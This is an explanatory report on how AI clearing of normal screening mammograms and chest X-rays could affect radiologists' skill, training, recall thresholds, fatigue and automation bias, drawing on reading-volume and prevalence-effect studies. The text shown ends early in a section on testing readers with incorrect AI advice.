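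### Busy readers raise fewer false alarms

Screening services record each reader's decisions, so researchers can compare readers by how many scans they read. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) compared 759 readers in England, who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women over three years. It counted only their decisions as first reader, since a second reader may have seen the first reader's opinion. The table gives values from the study's fitted model.

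| Mammograms read a year | Women the reader wanted to recall | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers who examined 2,000 mammograms a year found cancers at the same rate as those who examined 5,000, but wanted to recall about 50 more women in every 10,000.

The pattern is similar in Norway. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports that Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues analysed 2.3 million readings that 121 radiologists made between 2006 and 2016. Unlike the English study, theirs measured sensitivity. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

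| Mammograms read a year | Sensitivity | False alarms before consensus | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 5.3% | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 89% | 4.0% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 3.6% | 3.1 |

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, and it separates skill from caution. A reader can cut false alarms simply by becoming more reluctant to recall anyone, but will then miss more cancers. The formula is

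d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the standard version of the theory, a reader who only moves their threshold keeps the same d′, while a reader who gets better at telling cancer from healthy tissue has a higher one. Busier Norwegian readers had a higher d′, so they weren't just more reluctant to recall women. Most of the difference appeared below 4,000 readings a year.

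The results from Norway and England differ at very high reading volumes. In Norway, detection dropped from 4.7 cancers per 1,000 at 10,000 readings a year to 3.9 at 18,000, though few radiologists read that many. Hoff and colleagues put the best range at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year. In England, recalls kept falling as volume rose to 15,000 readings a year, while detection stayed flat.

American radiologists read much less, but those who read more also had fewer false alarms and similar sensitivity in a study of 120 radiologists and 783,965 screening mammograms. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read* describes the study, which Diana Buist led.

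Smaller studies are less consistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* lists 14 studies that compared reading volume with sensitivity. Eight found no relationship, five found that higher-volume readers had higher sensitivity, and one found a nonlinear relationship. Of 12 studies on specificity, five found no relationship and five found that higher-volume readers did better. The large studies of actual screening deserve more weight, because many of the others had few readers or used test sets instead of patients.

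Even so, the finding that volume barely affects sensitivity is less secure than the one about false alarms. If a reader with a true sensitivity of 85% sees 32 cancers in a year, their measured sensitivity will vary by about six percentage points through chance alone. The same reader sees thousands of healthy women, so a change in false alarms shows up much sooner. Pooling hundreds of readers helps, but those who read least contribute the fewest cancers. The English study also didn't follow women to count interval cancers, so we can't tell from its flat detection rate how many cancers each reader missed.

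### Do good readers simply read more?

These studies compare different readers, and none of them reduced the number of scans a group read and then retested the group. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* gives three possible reasons why busy readers do better. Practice may improve accuracy. Services may give more work to readers who are already accurate. Or busy readers may do better because they work in longer sessions, as there is reasonable evidence that specificity improves during a session.

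Autonomous clearing would affect readers differently under each of these explanations. If practice is the cause, readers whose lists shrink will gradually raise more false alarms. If accurate readers are simply given more work, losing that work will not change their skill. If long sessions are the cause, shorter lists could make readers perform worse immediately, without any loss of skill. The service could fix that by saving up scans and having them read in one batch.

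The Norwegian figures on career experience suggest that practice helps, at least early on. AuntMinnieEurope reports a false-alarm rate of 6.7% for radiologists who had read 500 screening mammograms in total, 3.6% for those who had read 20,000 and 3.2% for those who had read 100,000. Sensitivity was 89%, 89% and 88%. Such a steep early drop is hard to explain by services giving good readers more work, although some poor readers may have left before reaching 20,000.

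Practice probably teaches readers which patients not to recall, with most of the benefit coming in the first 20,000 scans. For experienced readers, there is little sign that reading a few thousand more or fewer scans a year affects how many cancers they find.

### Scans, cancers and feedback

Autonomous clearing also increases the share of a reader's scans that show cancer, a change the volume studies didn't cover. An English reader who examines 2,000 mammograms a year finds about 15 cancers. The reader in the AITIC example examines fewer, about 1,820, but 32 of them show cancer. If seeing cancers maintains skill, the volume studies make clearing look more harmful than it would be.

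Readers would also keep most of their feedback. A reader usually learns the outcome when a woman is recalled for further tests, and AITIC's AI strategy recalled slightly more women than ordinary double reading. When a reader passes a normal scan, they usually hear nothing more about it unless the other reader disagreed or the woman later develops an interval cancer. Those 3,180 cleared scans would therefore have shown the reader many healthy breasts but provided very little correction.

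Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014) tried to isolate the effect of feedback in another American study, *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*. They compared 96 radiologists by how often each did the follow-up imaging on women they had recalled themselves.

| Own recalls followed up a year | Sensitivity | False alarms | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
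| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 3.1 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 4.5 |

Buist and colleagues take this as support for the idea that radiologists improve by seeing how their own recalls turn out. Sensitivity differed more here than between high-volume and low-volume readers in Norway. But d′ is 2.4 in both rows, so on these averages the two groups were equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and those who followed up more of their own cases were more willing to recall. Recalling more women may also have led to more follow-up, rather than the reverse, since it gives a radiologist more of their own recalls to follow up. The radiologists who did more follow-up were also more likely to have had specialist breast training.

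Feedback may reduce false alarms more than reading volume does. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports a study in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms had a specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the seven who didn't, while sensitivity was about the same. Accuracy didn't differ between radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer, but radiologists who got feedback had higher specificity.

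Reading almost only normal scans doesn't seem ideal for finding cancer either. In the American study of 120 radiologists, detection was highest among those for whom at least one mammogram in five was diagnostic, meaning that it investigated a symptom or an earlier abnormal result. Radiologists who concentrated on screening had lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms (Buist et al.). Again, this could be due to a difference in willingness to recall, or in the women they saw.

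Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, suggest that readers may learn to find cancers and to avoid false alarms through separate processes. Most women who have follow-up tests turn out to be healthy, so the results mainly teach readers which findings they could have dismissed. They think learning to find cancer takes good initial training and enough time with each scan. They also say it is still unknown which aspect of experience improves readers' performance.

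The best reason to think experienced readers could do without the cleared scans is that they would still see many normal ones. Of the 1,820 mammograms left in the AITIC example, about 1,790 would be free of cancer, and these would be the normal scans the AI rated most suspicious. If readers mainly learn from normal scans which odd shadows to ignore, they should learn more from these than from the cleared ones. This is a fairly strong inference, but it assumes that what the AI rates as suspicious also looks odd to a person, and that readers don't need to see unremarkable breasts regularly to keep their sense of what is ordinary.

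### What the minimum volumes rest on

Screening rules don't distinguish between easy and difficult scans. They count how many a reader has read, and the required number varies about tenfold.

| | To keep reading | To qualify or take on a senior role |
|---|---|---|
| England | 5,000 a year | More than 5,000 read as a trainee, for a new consultant who settles disagreements |
| Germany | 5,000 women in 12 months | 3,000 women under supervision in 12 months |
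| United States | 960 in 24 months | 240 under supervision in six months |

In England, the *Arbitration guidance* for those who settle disagreements says the 5,000 mammograms a year should include at least 4,000 screening mammograms and 1,500 readings as first reader. Up to 1,000 can therefore come from women with symptoms, which helps explain why 42% of the readers in the English volume study examined fewer than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. The American numbers come from federal regulations in the eCFR.

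Germany enforces its minimum most strictly. KVN's *Antrag gemäß der Anlage 9.2 BMV-Ärzte zur Versorgung im Rahmen des Programms* (2025), an application form for doctors in Lower Saxony, reproduces the rules. A reader who falls short of the minimum can ask to have the counting period moved by three months. A reader who still falls short must read the mammograms of 3,000 women under supervision within a year or lose the licence.

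The rules change on 1 January 2027, but the minimum stays at 5,000 readings under KBV and GKV-Spitzenverband's *Änderung der Anlage 9.2 Bundesmantelvertrag-Ärzte (BMV-Ä)* (2026), an agreement between the national bodies for insurance doctors and health insurers. A reader who still falls short after the three-month shift gets another chance only if they have completed at least 3,000 readings and have a good explanation. They must then complete 5,000 in the next year, and a supervising doctor must also read the first 3,000.

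The reader left with 1,820 mammograms would fall below the English minimum and the new German minimum of 3,000, but would be well above the American one. European services that adopt clearing on AITIC's scale would therefore have to change their rules, find other scans that readers could count toward the minimum, or employ fewer readers.

There is little evidence for England's minimum of 5,000 scans a year. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* says that it began as expert opinion. The paper's own results support high minimums in general but not 5,000 in particular, because recalls decline steadily both below and above that number. Norway's results would support a minimum of about 4,000. In both countries, the main argument for a high minimum is that it spares healthy women unnecessary tests, so the English rule is weak evidence that readers need 5,000 scans a year to catch cancers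 an AI has missed.

The American minimum is low partly because of concern about staffing. Buist's team estimated that requiring 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 American women a false alarm annually, and that requiring 1,500 would spare more than 117,000, with no loss of cancers found. But 38% of the radiologists they studied read fewer than 1,500 mammograms a year. Group Health Research Institute warns that many radiologists might give up mammography if the minimum rose, which would reduce women's access to screening.

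Rosenberg and Seidenwurm propose that any minimum should also include a number of cancers detected, and that cancers in specially prepared sets of scans should count towards it. A rule like that would suit a service with autonomous clearing much better, because the AITIC reader would meet a requirement based on cancers but not one based on scans.

Both European programmes require feedback that doesn't depend on how many scans a reader reads. German readers receive their rates of detected cancers, false alarms and misses every six months, discuss them with a senior doctor at least once a year, and take an annual test on a set of mammograms. In England, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening* requires readers to take part in external tests and reviews of interval cancers, and to go through their own results at an annual appraisal. A service could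 keep all these checks even if AI cleared most of its scans.

### Fewer scans each, or fewer readers

When a service has fewer scans to read, it can reduce every reader's workload or give the remaining scans to a few readers. Suppose 20 people each read 5,000 mammograms a year, for a total of 100,000 readings. A 63.6% cut leaves 36,400 readings. The table assumes that the AI never clears a scan with cancer.

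| | Before clearing | All 20 keep reading | Seven keep reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per person | 5,000 | 1,820 | 5,200 |
| Normal scans per person | about 4,970 | about 1,790 | about 5,110 |
| Cancers per person | about 32 | about 32 | about 90 |

If all 20 keep reading, each person's screen reading falls from about 82 hours a year to 30. This assumes 59 seconds a scan, the average in the Aberdeen study, and the 30 hours would be somewhat higher if the remaining scans take longer. Going by the English data, and assuming that practice is what matters, recalls would probably rise by roughly half a percentage point. Radiologists could spend some of the freed hours in clinics, examining women with symptoms and taking biopsies, which might do more for their ability to recognise cancer than reading the cleared scans did.

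If seven keep reading, they meet the European minimums and each sees nearly three times as many cancers as before. The service can also choose its best readers, which could raise the average standard considerably. In the Dutch study of paired readers, specialists found most of the extra cancers that second readers detected. This is the better arrangement on the measures used in the volume studies.

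But 13 people stop reading screening mammograms, and any skill they lose won't appear in the results of the seven who remain. When one of the seven retires, the service loses a seventh of its expertise. It also has fewer people to teach trainees and settle disagreements. Current minimum reading volumes push services towards having fewer readers, and so do budgets, because a service saves more by employing seven readers than by keeping 20 who each read less.

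Losing readers worries me because it follows directly from the staffing decision, whereas the loss of skill among those who stay is uncertain and, for experienced readers, probably small.

### Learning from the scans that remain

Trainees who start after AI begins clearing normal scans still have to build the skill that experienced readers need to maintain. In Norway, false alarms fell steeply over a radiologist's first 20,000 screening mammograms. Reading that many takes four years at 5,000 a year, but 11 years at 1,820 a year. Clearing could therefore lead to never-skilling, where trainees never acquire the skill, even if they never see an AI's opinion on a scan.

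Counting scans alone may exaggerate the harm to training. A new German reader who completes the 3,000 supervised readings on an ordinary list sees about 19 cancers. On the list left after applying AITIC's rule, 3,000 readings would include about 52. The trainee would also see more of the normal scans that residents find hard to dismiss. But the service would have to screen nearly three times as many women to provide those 3,000 readings, so it could struggle to train as many people.

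Prepared teaching sets can show readers cancers much faster than daily work does. A 200-mammogram test given to 28 radiologists included about 30 scans that showed cancer, nearly as many as a reader of 5,000 mammograms a year sees in a year. At normal speed, the set takes little more than three hours to read. A teacher can also give the answer immediately, while in practice the result of a recall takes days or weeks and news of a missed cancer can take years. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm recommend using such sets to shorten training, as well as mixing known cancers into ordinary reading lists.

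The same test shows why teaching sets may be a poor way to learn when to recall. The 28 radiologists marked 36% of the cancer-free mammograms as positive, many times the rate in European screening. This was partly because "probably benign" counted as positive, but the rate was still about 16% without those answers. Radiologists know that a test contains many cancers and that a wrong answer won't harm a patient. A trainee who learned only from such sets might recognise tumours well but still recall far too many healthy women.

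Trainees probably need to practise on sets rich in cancer to learn what tumours look like, and on ordinary lists with feedback to learn which features don't need follow-up. A service could give them batches of cleared mammograms to read, with no woman waiting for the result, and mix in known cancers so that they had a reason to look carefully. Replacing all 3,180 scans missing from one reader's year would take about 52 hours at normal speed, which would reduce the time that clearing was supposed to save.

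Evidence from mammography may not apply to chest X-rays. Healthy chests vary so much that a normal chest X-ray can teach a trainee more than a normal mammogram can. The Lithuanian radiologist who saw no educational value in healthy chest X-rays may be right about experienced colleagues but wrong about first-year trainees. The effect of having AI clear normal scans would also depend heavily on where the trainee worked. ChestLink could clear few of the X-rays in the Danish hospital study, so it would hardly change a trainee's list there, but it could clear most of the X-rays from occupational checks at the Šeškinė clinic.

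Neither the volume studies nor the laboratory experiments compare trainees who learned from shortened lists and teaching sets with trainees who read ordinary lists. Before it started using AI to clear scans, a large screening service could run that comparison fairly cheaply by dividing its new readers between the two kinds of training and testing them on the same mammograms a year later.

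## How does judgement shift when the normal scans are gone?

A reader's willingness to call a scan abnormal can change within an afternoon, whereas skill builds up over thousands of scans. Clearing normal scans could change that willingness straight away, because it makes disease more common among the scans people still read. If AI cleared the same share of mammograms as in AITIC, and none of the cancers, the prevalence of cancer among the remaining mammograms would rise from 6.3 to about 17 per 1,000.

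People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Clearing normal scans makes cancer more common among those left, so readers should catch more of the remaining cancers but also raise more false alarms. The size of both changes is harder to predict, because most studies of the effect compare lists whose prevalence differs far more than it does before and after clearing.

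### Why people miss rare things

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that volunteers in laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Part of the increase may come from habit, since someone who has pressed "no" dozens of times in a row may press it again before thinking.

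*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes Wolfe's own explanation, which involves two thresholds. A searcher moves from one suspicious spot to the next, decides whether there is enough evidence to report each one, and stops when more looking no longer seems worthwhile. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report a spot, and they also stop looking sooner.

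The effect can even reverse. In one experiment, volunteers sorting simple images became more willing to call an ambiguous image a target as targets got rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the effect depends on whether people get feedback. Radiologists get feedback on the women they recall and little on the rest, so results from volunteers may not carry over.

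### What an ideal reader would do

Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for a given prevalence. Let M be the harm of missing a cancer and F the harm of a false alarm. A reader should flag a scan when the expected harm of passing it is greater than the expected harm of flagging it, which works out as

L > (1−p)/p × F/M

Here p is the prevalence, and L is how many times more likely the scan's appearance is in a woman with cancer than in a healthy woman. (1−p)/p is the odds that a woman on the list is healthy. Clearing normal scans on AITIC's scale would cut those odds from about 158 to about 57, so an ideal reader would flag a scan at an L little more than a third as high as before.

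The Norwegian radiologists who read 4,000 mammograms a year caught 89% of cancers and raised false alarms on 4.0% of healthy women. If they lowered their threshold by this much but could still tell women with cancer from healthy women equally well, they would catch about 94% of cancers and raise false alarms on about 8% of healthy women.

That is probably the most an ideal reader would shift, because the calculation treats the remaining healthy scans as typical, but the AI removed the ones that looked least suspicious. The AI's decision not to clear a mammogram makes a faint shadow on it more likely to be cancer, but only if the AI's score reflects something the reader couldn't already see. Removing other women's scans from the list doesn't change that likelihood. An ideal reader would judge every remaining scan as before if the score added nothing, and would make the full shift if the score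 were entirely independent of what the reader sees.

The truth is somewhere in between, because AI and human readers miss some of the same tumours. A reader who makes the full shift only because cancers have become more common will recall too many women.

Auditing is harder for the same reason. In AITIC, about one in 1,800 of the low-scoring mammograms came from a woman with a known cancer. Someone who read only those mammograms would have good reason to pass nearly all of them, and would probably pass some of the cancers too.

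### The same scans on a list with more disease

The most realistic test of the prevalence effect in breast screening took place in an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The cases had invented names, and no radiologist reported noticing one. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours.

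The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the test session. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be chance. The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in daily work were visible, since all six readers in the test session found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The sitting was an experiment and the daily work was not, but it is unlikely that being in an experiment simply makes readers better. Evans and colleagues expect radiologists to try harder when they think a patient is real. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) give that some support in *The "laboratory" effect*, where radiologists read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory. But the same result shows that laboratory figures may not hold in a clinic.

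In an earlier experiment, published in 2003, Gur's group had readers look for abnormalities in chest X-rays on lists where between 2% and 28% of the scans showed them. Prevalence made no difference to overall accuracy, measured as the area under the curve. This is the chance that a reader rates a random diseased scan as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so it reflects how well readers rank scans, whatever their threshold. When the group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a moved threshold, which makes their results compatible with the other group's prevalence effect. The bottom of Gur's range is close to the prevalence on a real list after AI has cleared normal scans.

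Expectation alone may change how people read scans. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, and led them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports that the researchers found no evidence of an effect on interpretative skill. But the radiologists looked at the X-rays for longer when they expected more abnormal ones. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* calculates from this and a similar study that radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal X-ray when they expected nine abnormal ones in 30, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

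In another experiment, 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that raised or lowered their expectations of disease. Higher expectations led them to report disease that wasn't there, according to *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016).

### Red dots in an emergency department

At a British hospital, radiographers sorted X-rays by putting a red dot on any they thought looked abnormal, and 26 junior doctors then interpreted both the marked and unmarked X-rays. *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests* (Willis, 2012) analysed 967 of these X-rays. Of those with a dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of the rest.

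The doctors caught 95.8% of the abnormalities on dotted X-rays and 78.3% on the others. Their specificity was 56.0% with a dot and 92.3% without. Willis also compared diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds of a flag on an abnormal scan by the odds of a flag on a normal one. These were almost the same, at 37.3 and 36.1, which suggests that the doctors had changed their threshold for flagging a scan but not their ability to interpret X-rays. However, the confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 3.6 to 101.3, so their ability could still have changed.

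A red dot also resembles an AI's refusal to clear a scan, since both are signs that something looked suspicious. The normal X-rays with dots presumably looked odd to the radiographers who marked them, so some of the extra false alarms may come from harder scans rather than from a lower threshold for calling a scan abnormal. The same would be true of any set of scans that an AI didn't clear.

### Half the mammograms with cancer

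*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested the effect on a far more extreme list of 758 mammograms from Swedish screening between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists read them using the Swedish procedure, with two readings of each scan and a consensus discussion of anything either reader flagged. Nobody told them how common cancer was. At least six weeks later, they repeated the process with an AI system's scores and marks on the images.

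| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| List with 50% cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any discussion | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the radiologists recalled 75 more of the 379 women with cancer and 118 more of the 379 healthy women than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and lowered their threshold for recall without meaning to.

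The AI then made the radiologists less willing to flag scans, partly reversing the earlier shift. Its threshold had been changed from the developers' setting to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, so it was much less likely to flag a scan than these readers were. With the AI's results, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. Most of the net loss was in small tumours. The number of invasive cancers they found fell from 134 to 119 for those of 15 mm or less, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones. The readers were most likely to drop a suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue. Reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

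These results show that a list can change a reader's decisions, but we can't use them to predict how much clearing normal scans would change those decisions. A prevalence of 50% is about 29 times that of the remaining list in the AITIC example. Different radiologists did the original screening, and they knew about symptoms and past biopsies. The study's radiologists didn't have that information or earlier mammograms for comparison. Without earlier images, a reader can't easily dismiss a harmless lump that has looked the same for six years.

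The measure d′ should stay the same when a reader only moves the threshold, so it helps to show how much of each change was a threshold shift. The values below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, daily work | 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, one sitting | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Willis, no red dot | 13% | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
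| Willis, red dot | 77% | 96% | 44% | 1.9 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | below 1% | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, enriched list without AI | 50% | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |

Sensitivity and false alarms rose together with prevalence in all three studies, as expected if readers lower their threshold. However, d′ rose in one study and fell in two. It fell so much in the Swedish study that a lower threshold probably isn't the whole explanation. Missing old images and different readers could account for the rest. So could the d′ formula, which fits badly when many cancers are invisible on the mammogram, because a lower threshold then adds false alarms without finding those cancers.

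### Shorter lists on paper and in practice

Studies of chest X-rays have tried to estimate what happens when AI removes the normal ones first. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system that sorted 5,887 X-rays from South Korean health checks. At the more aggressive of two thresholds, it removed 42.9% of the normal X-rays and 3.5% of those with a visible abnormality. Nine doctors also read a sample of 480. With the X-rays that the AI classed as normal removed, average specificity rose from 84.6% to 88.8% for the three specialist chest radiologists and from 79.1% to 84.2% for the three doctors who weren't radiologists, without a fall in sensitivity.

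All nine doctors read all 480 X-rays, so none worked from the shorter list the AI would have left. Yoo and colleagues then counted as normal every X-ray that the AI had removed, whatever the doctor had written. This erased any false alarms on the removed X-rays, so specificity could only rise or stay the same. Sensitivity couldn't change, because the AI happened to remove none of the 28 abnormal X-rays in the sample. The simulation is a fair estimate of how many false alarms clearing would prevent if the doctors' judgement stayed the same.

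A larger simulation used X-rays from 1,964 outpatients, 236 of whom had disease. When radiologists read every X-ray without AI, sensitivity was 82.6% and specificity was 86.7%. When the half with the lowest AI scores counted as normal and radiologists read the rest with the AI's help, sensitivity was 83.5% and specificity was 90.4%. The second result therefore combines the effect of that help with the removal of false alarms from the half counted as normal. Because the shorter list was simulated, the study doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they spent months reading only the more suspicious half.

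AITIC is better evidence because radiologists in its AI strategy left the low-scoring mammograms unread. They recalled about 1,720 (15%) of the 11,384 women on the shorter list. Ordinary double reading recalled about 1,500 women from the full list, and some of those must have had low scores, so recalls among women on the shorter list rose by more than the 14.8% reported for the whole trial. The number of cancers detected on that list also rose, from 187 to 228.

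A lower threshold for recall would produce both more recalls and more detected cancers. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* adds that the AI strategy found a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours and of cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which also fits with readers acting on fainter signs. But the AI's marks could have had the same effect by pointing readers to those signs, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

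The tomosynthesis results suggest that higher cancer prevalence among the remaining scans wasn't the main cause of the rise in recalls. AI cut the reading workload for tomosynthesis only slightly more than the 62.1% that AuntMinnie reports for ordinary mammograms, so prevalence rose about equally in both. If higher prevalence had been the main cause, total recalls should have risen for both, but they rose clearly only for ordinary mammograms.

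### Does a list of difficult scans tire readers?

Removing the easy scans might exhaust readers, or it might keep them alert. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a study protocol, calls screen reading "frequently intellectually unchallenging". In other monotonous jobs, such as watching a radar screen, people detect less over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. CO-OPS looked for this effect in English breast screening.

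If attention fades through a batch, two readers who follow the same order are both least attentive for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1.19 million women from a trial in which the second reader worked backwards through half the batches, so that each woman would be more likely to have at least one fresh reader. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference well within what chance could produce.

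However, first readers recommended recalling 6.4% of the women at the start of a batch and 4.6% of those in 40th place. A later analysis, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed readers through as many as 200 women without a 20-minute break and counted cancers that surfaced within three years. Sensitivity held steady, while the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. After a night away from reading, the recall rate started again at about 5%.

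A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar drop in false alarms over the first 100 cases, about 10 per 1,000, but also a small drop in detection, 0.2 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries become more reluctant to recall as a session goes on. English readers start out so willing to recall that they can become more reluctant without missing more cancers, while Norwegian readers may miss a few more.

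A typical batch in CO-OPS had 35 women, and clearing scans by AITIC's rule would leave about 13. A reader who stopped after 13 would read only in the early part of the session, when false alarms are most common. A service could avoid that by combining several batches.

CO-OPS provides little evidence about fatigue from difficult scans, since nearly all its mammograms were normal. The closest evidence is the 2014 reanalysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of six laboratory studies in which 41% to 76% of the scans were abnormal. Readers' sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over the course of 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over the course of 100 chest X-rays. It rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms and didn't change significantly over 50 mammograms.

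The CT result is alarming, but those readers had to watch each scan scroll past at a fixed speed, whereas a radiologist at work can slow down or take a break. None of the six studies set out to measure how performance changes within a session, and none compared a list of hard scans with a mixed list. It is therefore unknown whether an easy normal scan gives a reader a useful rest.

When normal scans are removed, the remaining scans take longer to read on average. In a Singapore hospital where AI sorted chest X-rays and drafted the reports, radiologists took a median of 12 seconds to read a normal X-ray and almost two minutes to read a critical one, according to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026). Normal X-rays were 39% of the total but, judging by the medians, took only about an eighth of the reading time. A department would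 overload its radiologists if it planned their work as though clearing normal X-rays freed 39% of their time.

Total workload probably matters more than the mix of normal and abnormal scans. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and higher volumes were associated with more major discrepancies between readings. Among trainees on long shifts, major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. Clearing normal scans could reduce fatigue if readers worked shorter sessions, but could increase it if managers filled the same hours with only difficult scans.

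### Telling a moved threshold from lost skill

After AI starts clearing normal scans, a reader may recall more women because a larger share of the remaining scans show cancer, or because the reader is losing the ability to dismiss harmless shadows. In the first case, recalls should rise within days or weeks, and more cancers should be detected. In the second, recalls should rise over months or years, with few or no extra cancers detected. English readers who read few scans fit the second pattern, since they recalled more women than busy readers without finding more cancers.

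A moved threshold is also much easier to correct. Readers in CO-OPS changed theirs within a single session, so they could probably adapt fairly quickly if the AI failed and they had to read the full list again. But they might recall too many women at first. The shift calculated for the Norwegian readers would add about 400 false alarms per 10,000 women.

Services could try to set readers' threshold for flagging a scan by mixing known cancers into the list. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this idea with a search task that imitated breast screening. In its second experiment, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people became no better at telling targets from other images. Adding cancers can make readers more willing to flag a scan, but it can't make up for lost skill.

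Sensitivity alone can't distinguish the two changes, because a reader can lose skill and still catch as many cancers by recalling far more women. One reader's results for a year can't distinguish them either, because they include only about 32 cancers. A service would need to pool many readers' results, or have the same people read the same test set before clearing starts and again years later, and compare d′. None of the shorter-list studies did this. They show that judgement can shift quickly when the list changes, but they ended too soon to show whether skill fades.

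## Do readers catch AI errors on the scans they still see?

After AI clears some scans, readers usually still get its advice on the rest. In AITIC, radiologists missed far fewer cancers on the remaining scans with this advice than without it. But a reader who oversees an AI system also has to find the cancers it failed to point out, and in experiments readers catch fewer of those with AI than without it.

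### Two ways to follow a wrong machine

Automation bias can lead a reader to recall a healthy woman because the AI marked a harmless shadow (a false alarm), or to pass a scan with a tumour because the AI gave it a low score or did not mark it (a false reassurance). Further tests usually correct a false alarm within weeks, but a false reassurance may last until the woman finds a lump.

False reassurance matters most on the list of scans that the AI leaves for readers, because that list contains nearly all the cancers (241 of the 252 known cancers in AITIC) and may have only one reader. The reader also knows that the AI didn't clear any of these scans, which is a mild warning about each one. That warning is nearly always a false alarm, because nearly all of them are free of cancer.

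How strongly readers would react to that warning is unknown. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that clearing half of North American screening mammograms would raise the prevalence of cancer among the rest only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. But he wonders whether readers would act as if it were much higher.

The warning also doesn't show where the problem is. Suppose the AI keeps a mammogram on the list because of a harmless calcium deposit, and marks the deposit but not a tumour elsewhere in the breast. A reader who checks the mark, rightly dismisses it and moves on will miss the cancer. This may not be unusual, since the AI often marked the wrong place in the tomosynthesis study of interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support looked more at the areas the AI had flagged and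 less at the rest of the breast.

### Testing readers with wrong advice

Long before modern AI, researchers worried that computer support could make people's decisions worse. In 2009 Eugenio Alberdi, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues published a paper on why this sometimes happens. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), several studies found that computer-aided detection (CAD) could impair radiologists' performance. Overreliance on CAD's marks may have contributed to its disappointing record, which people usually blame on the software.

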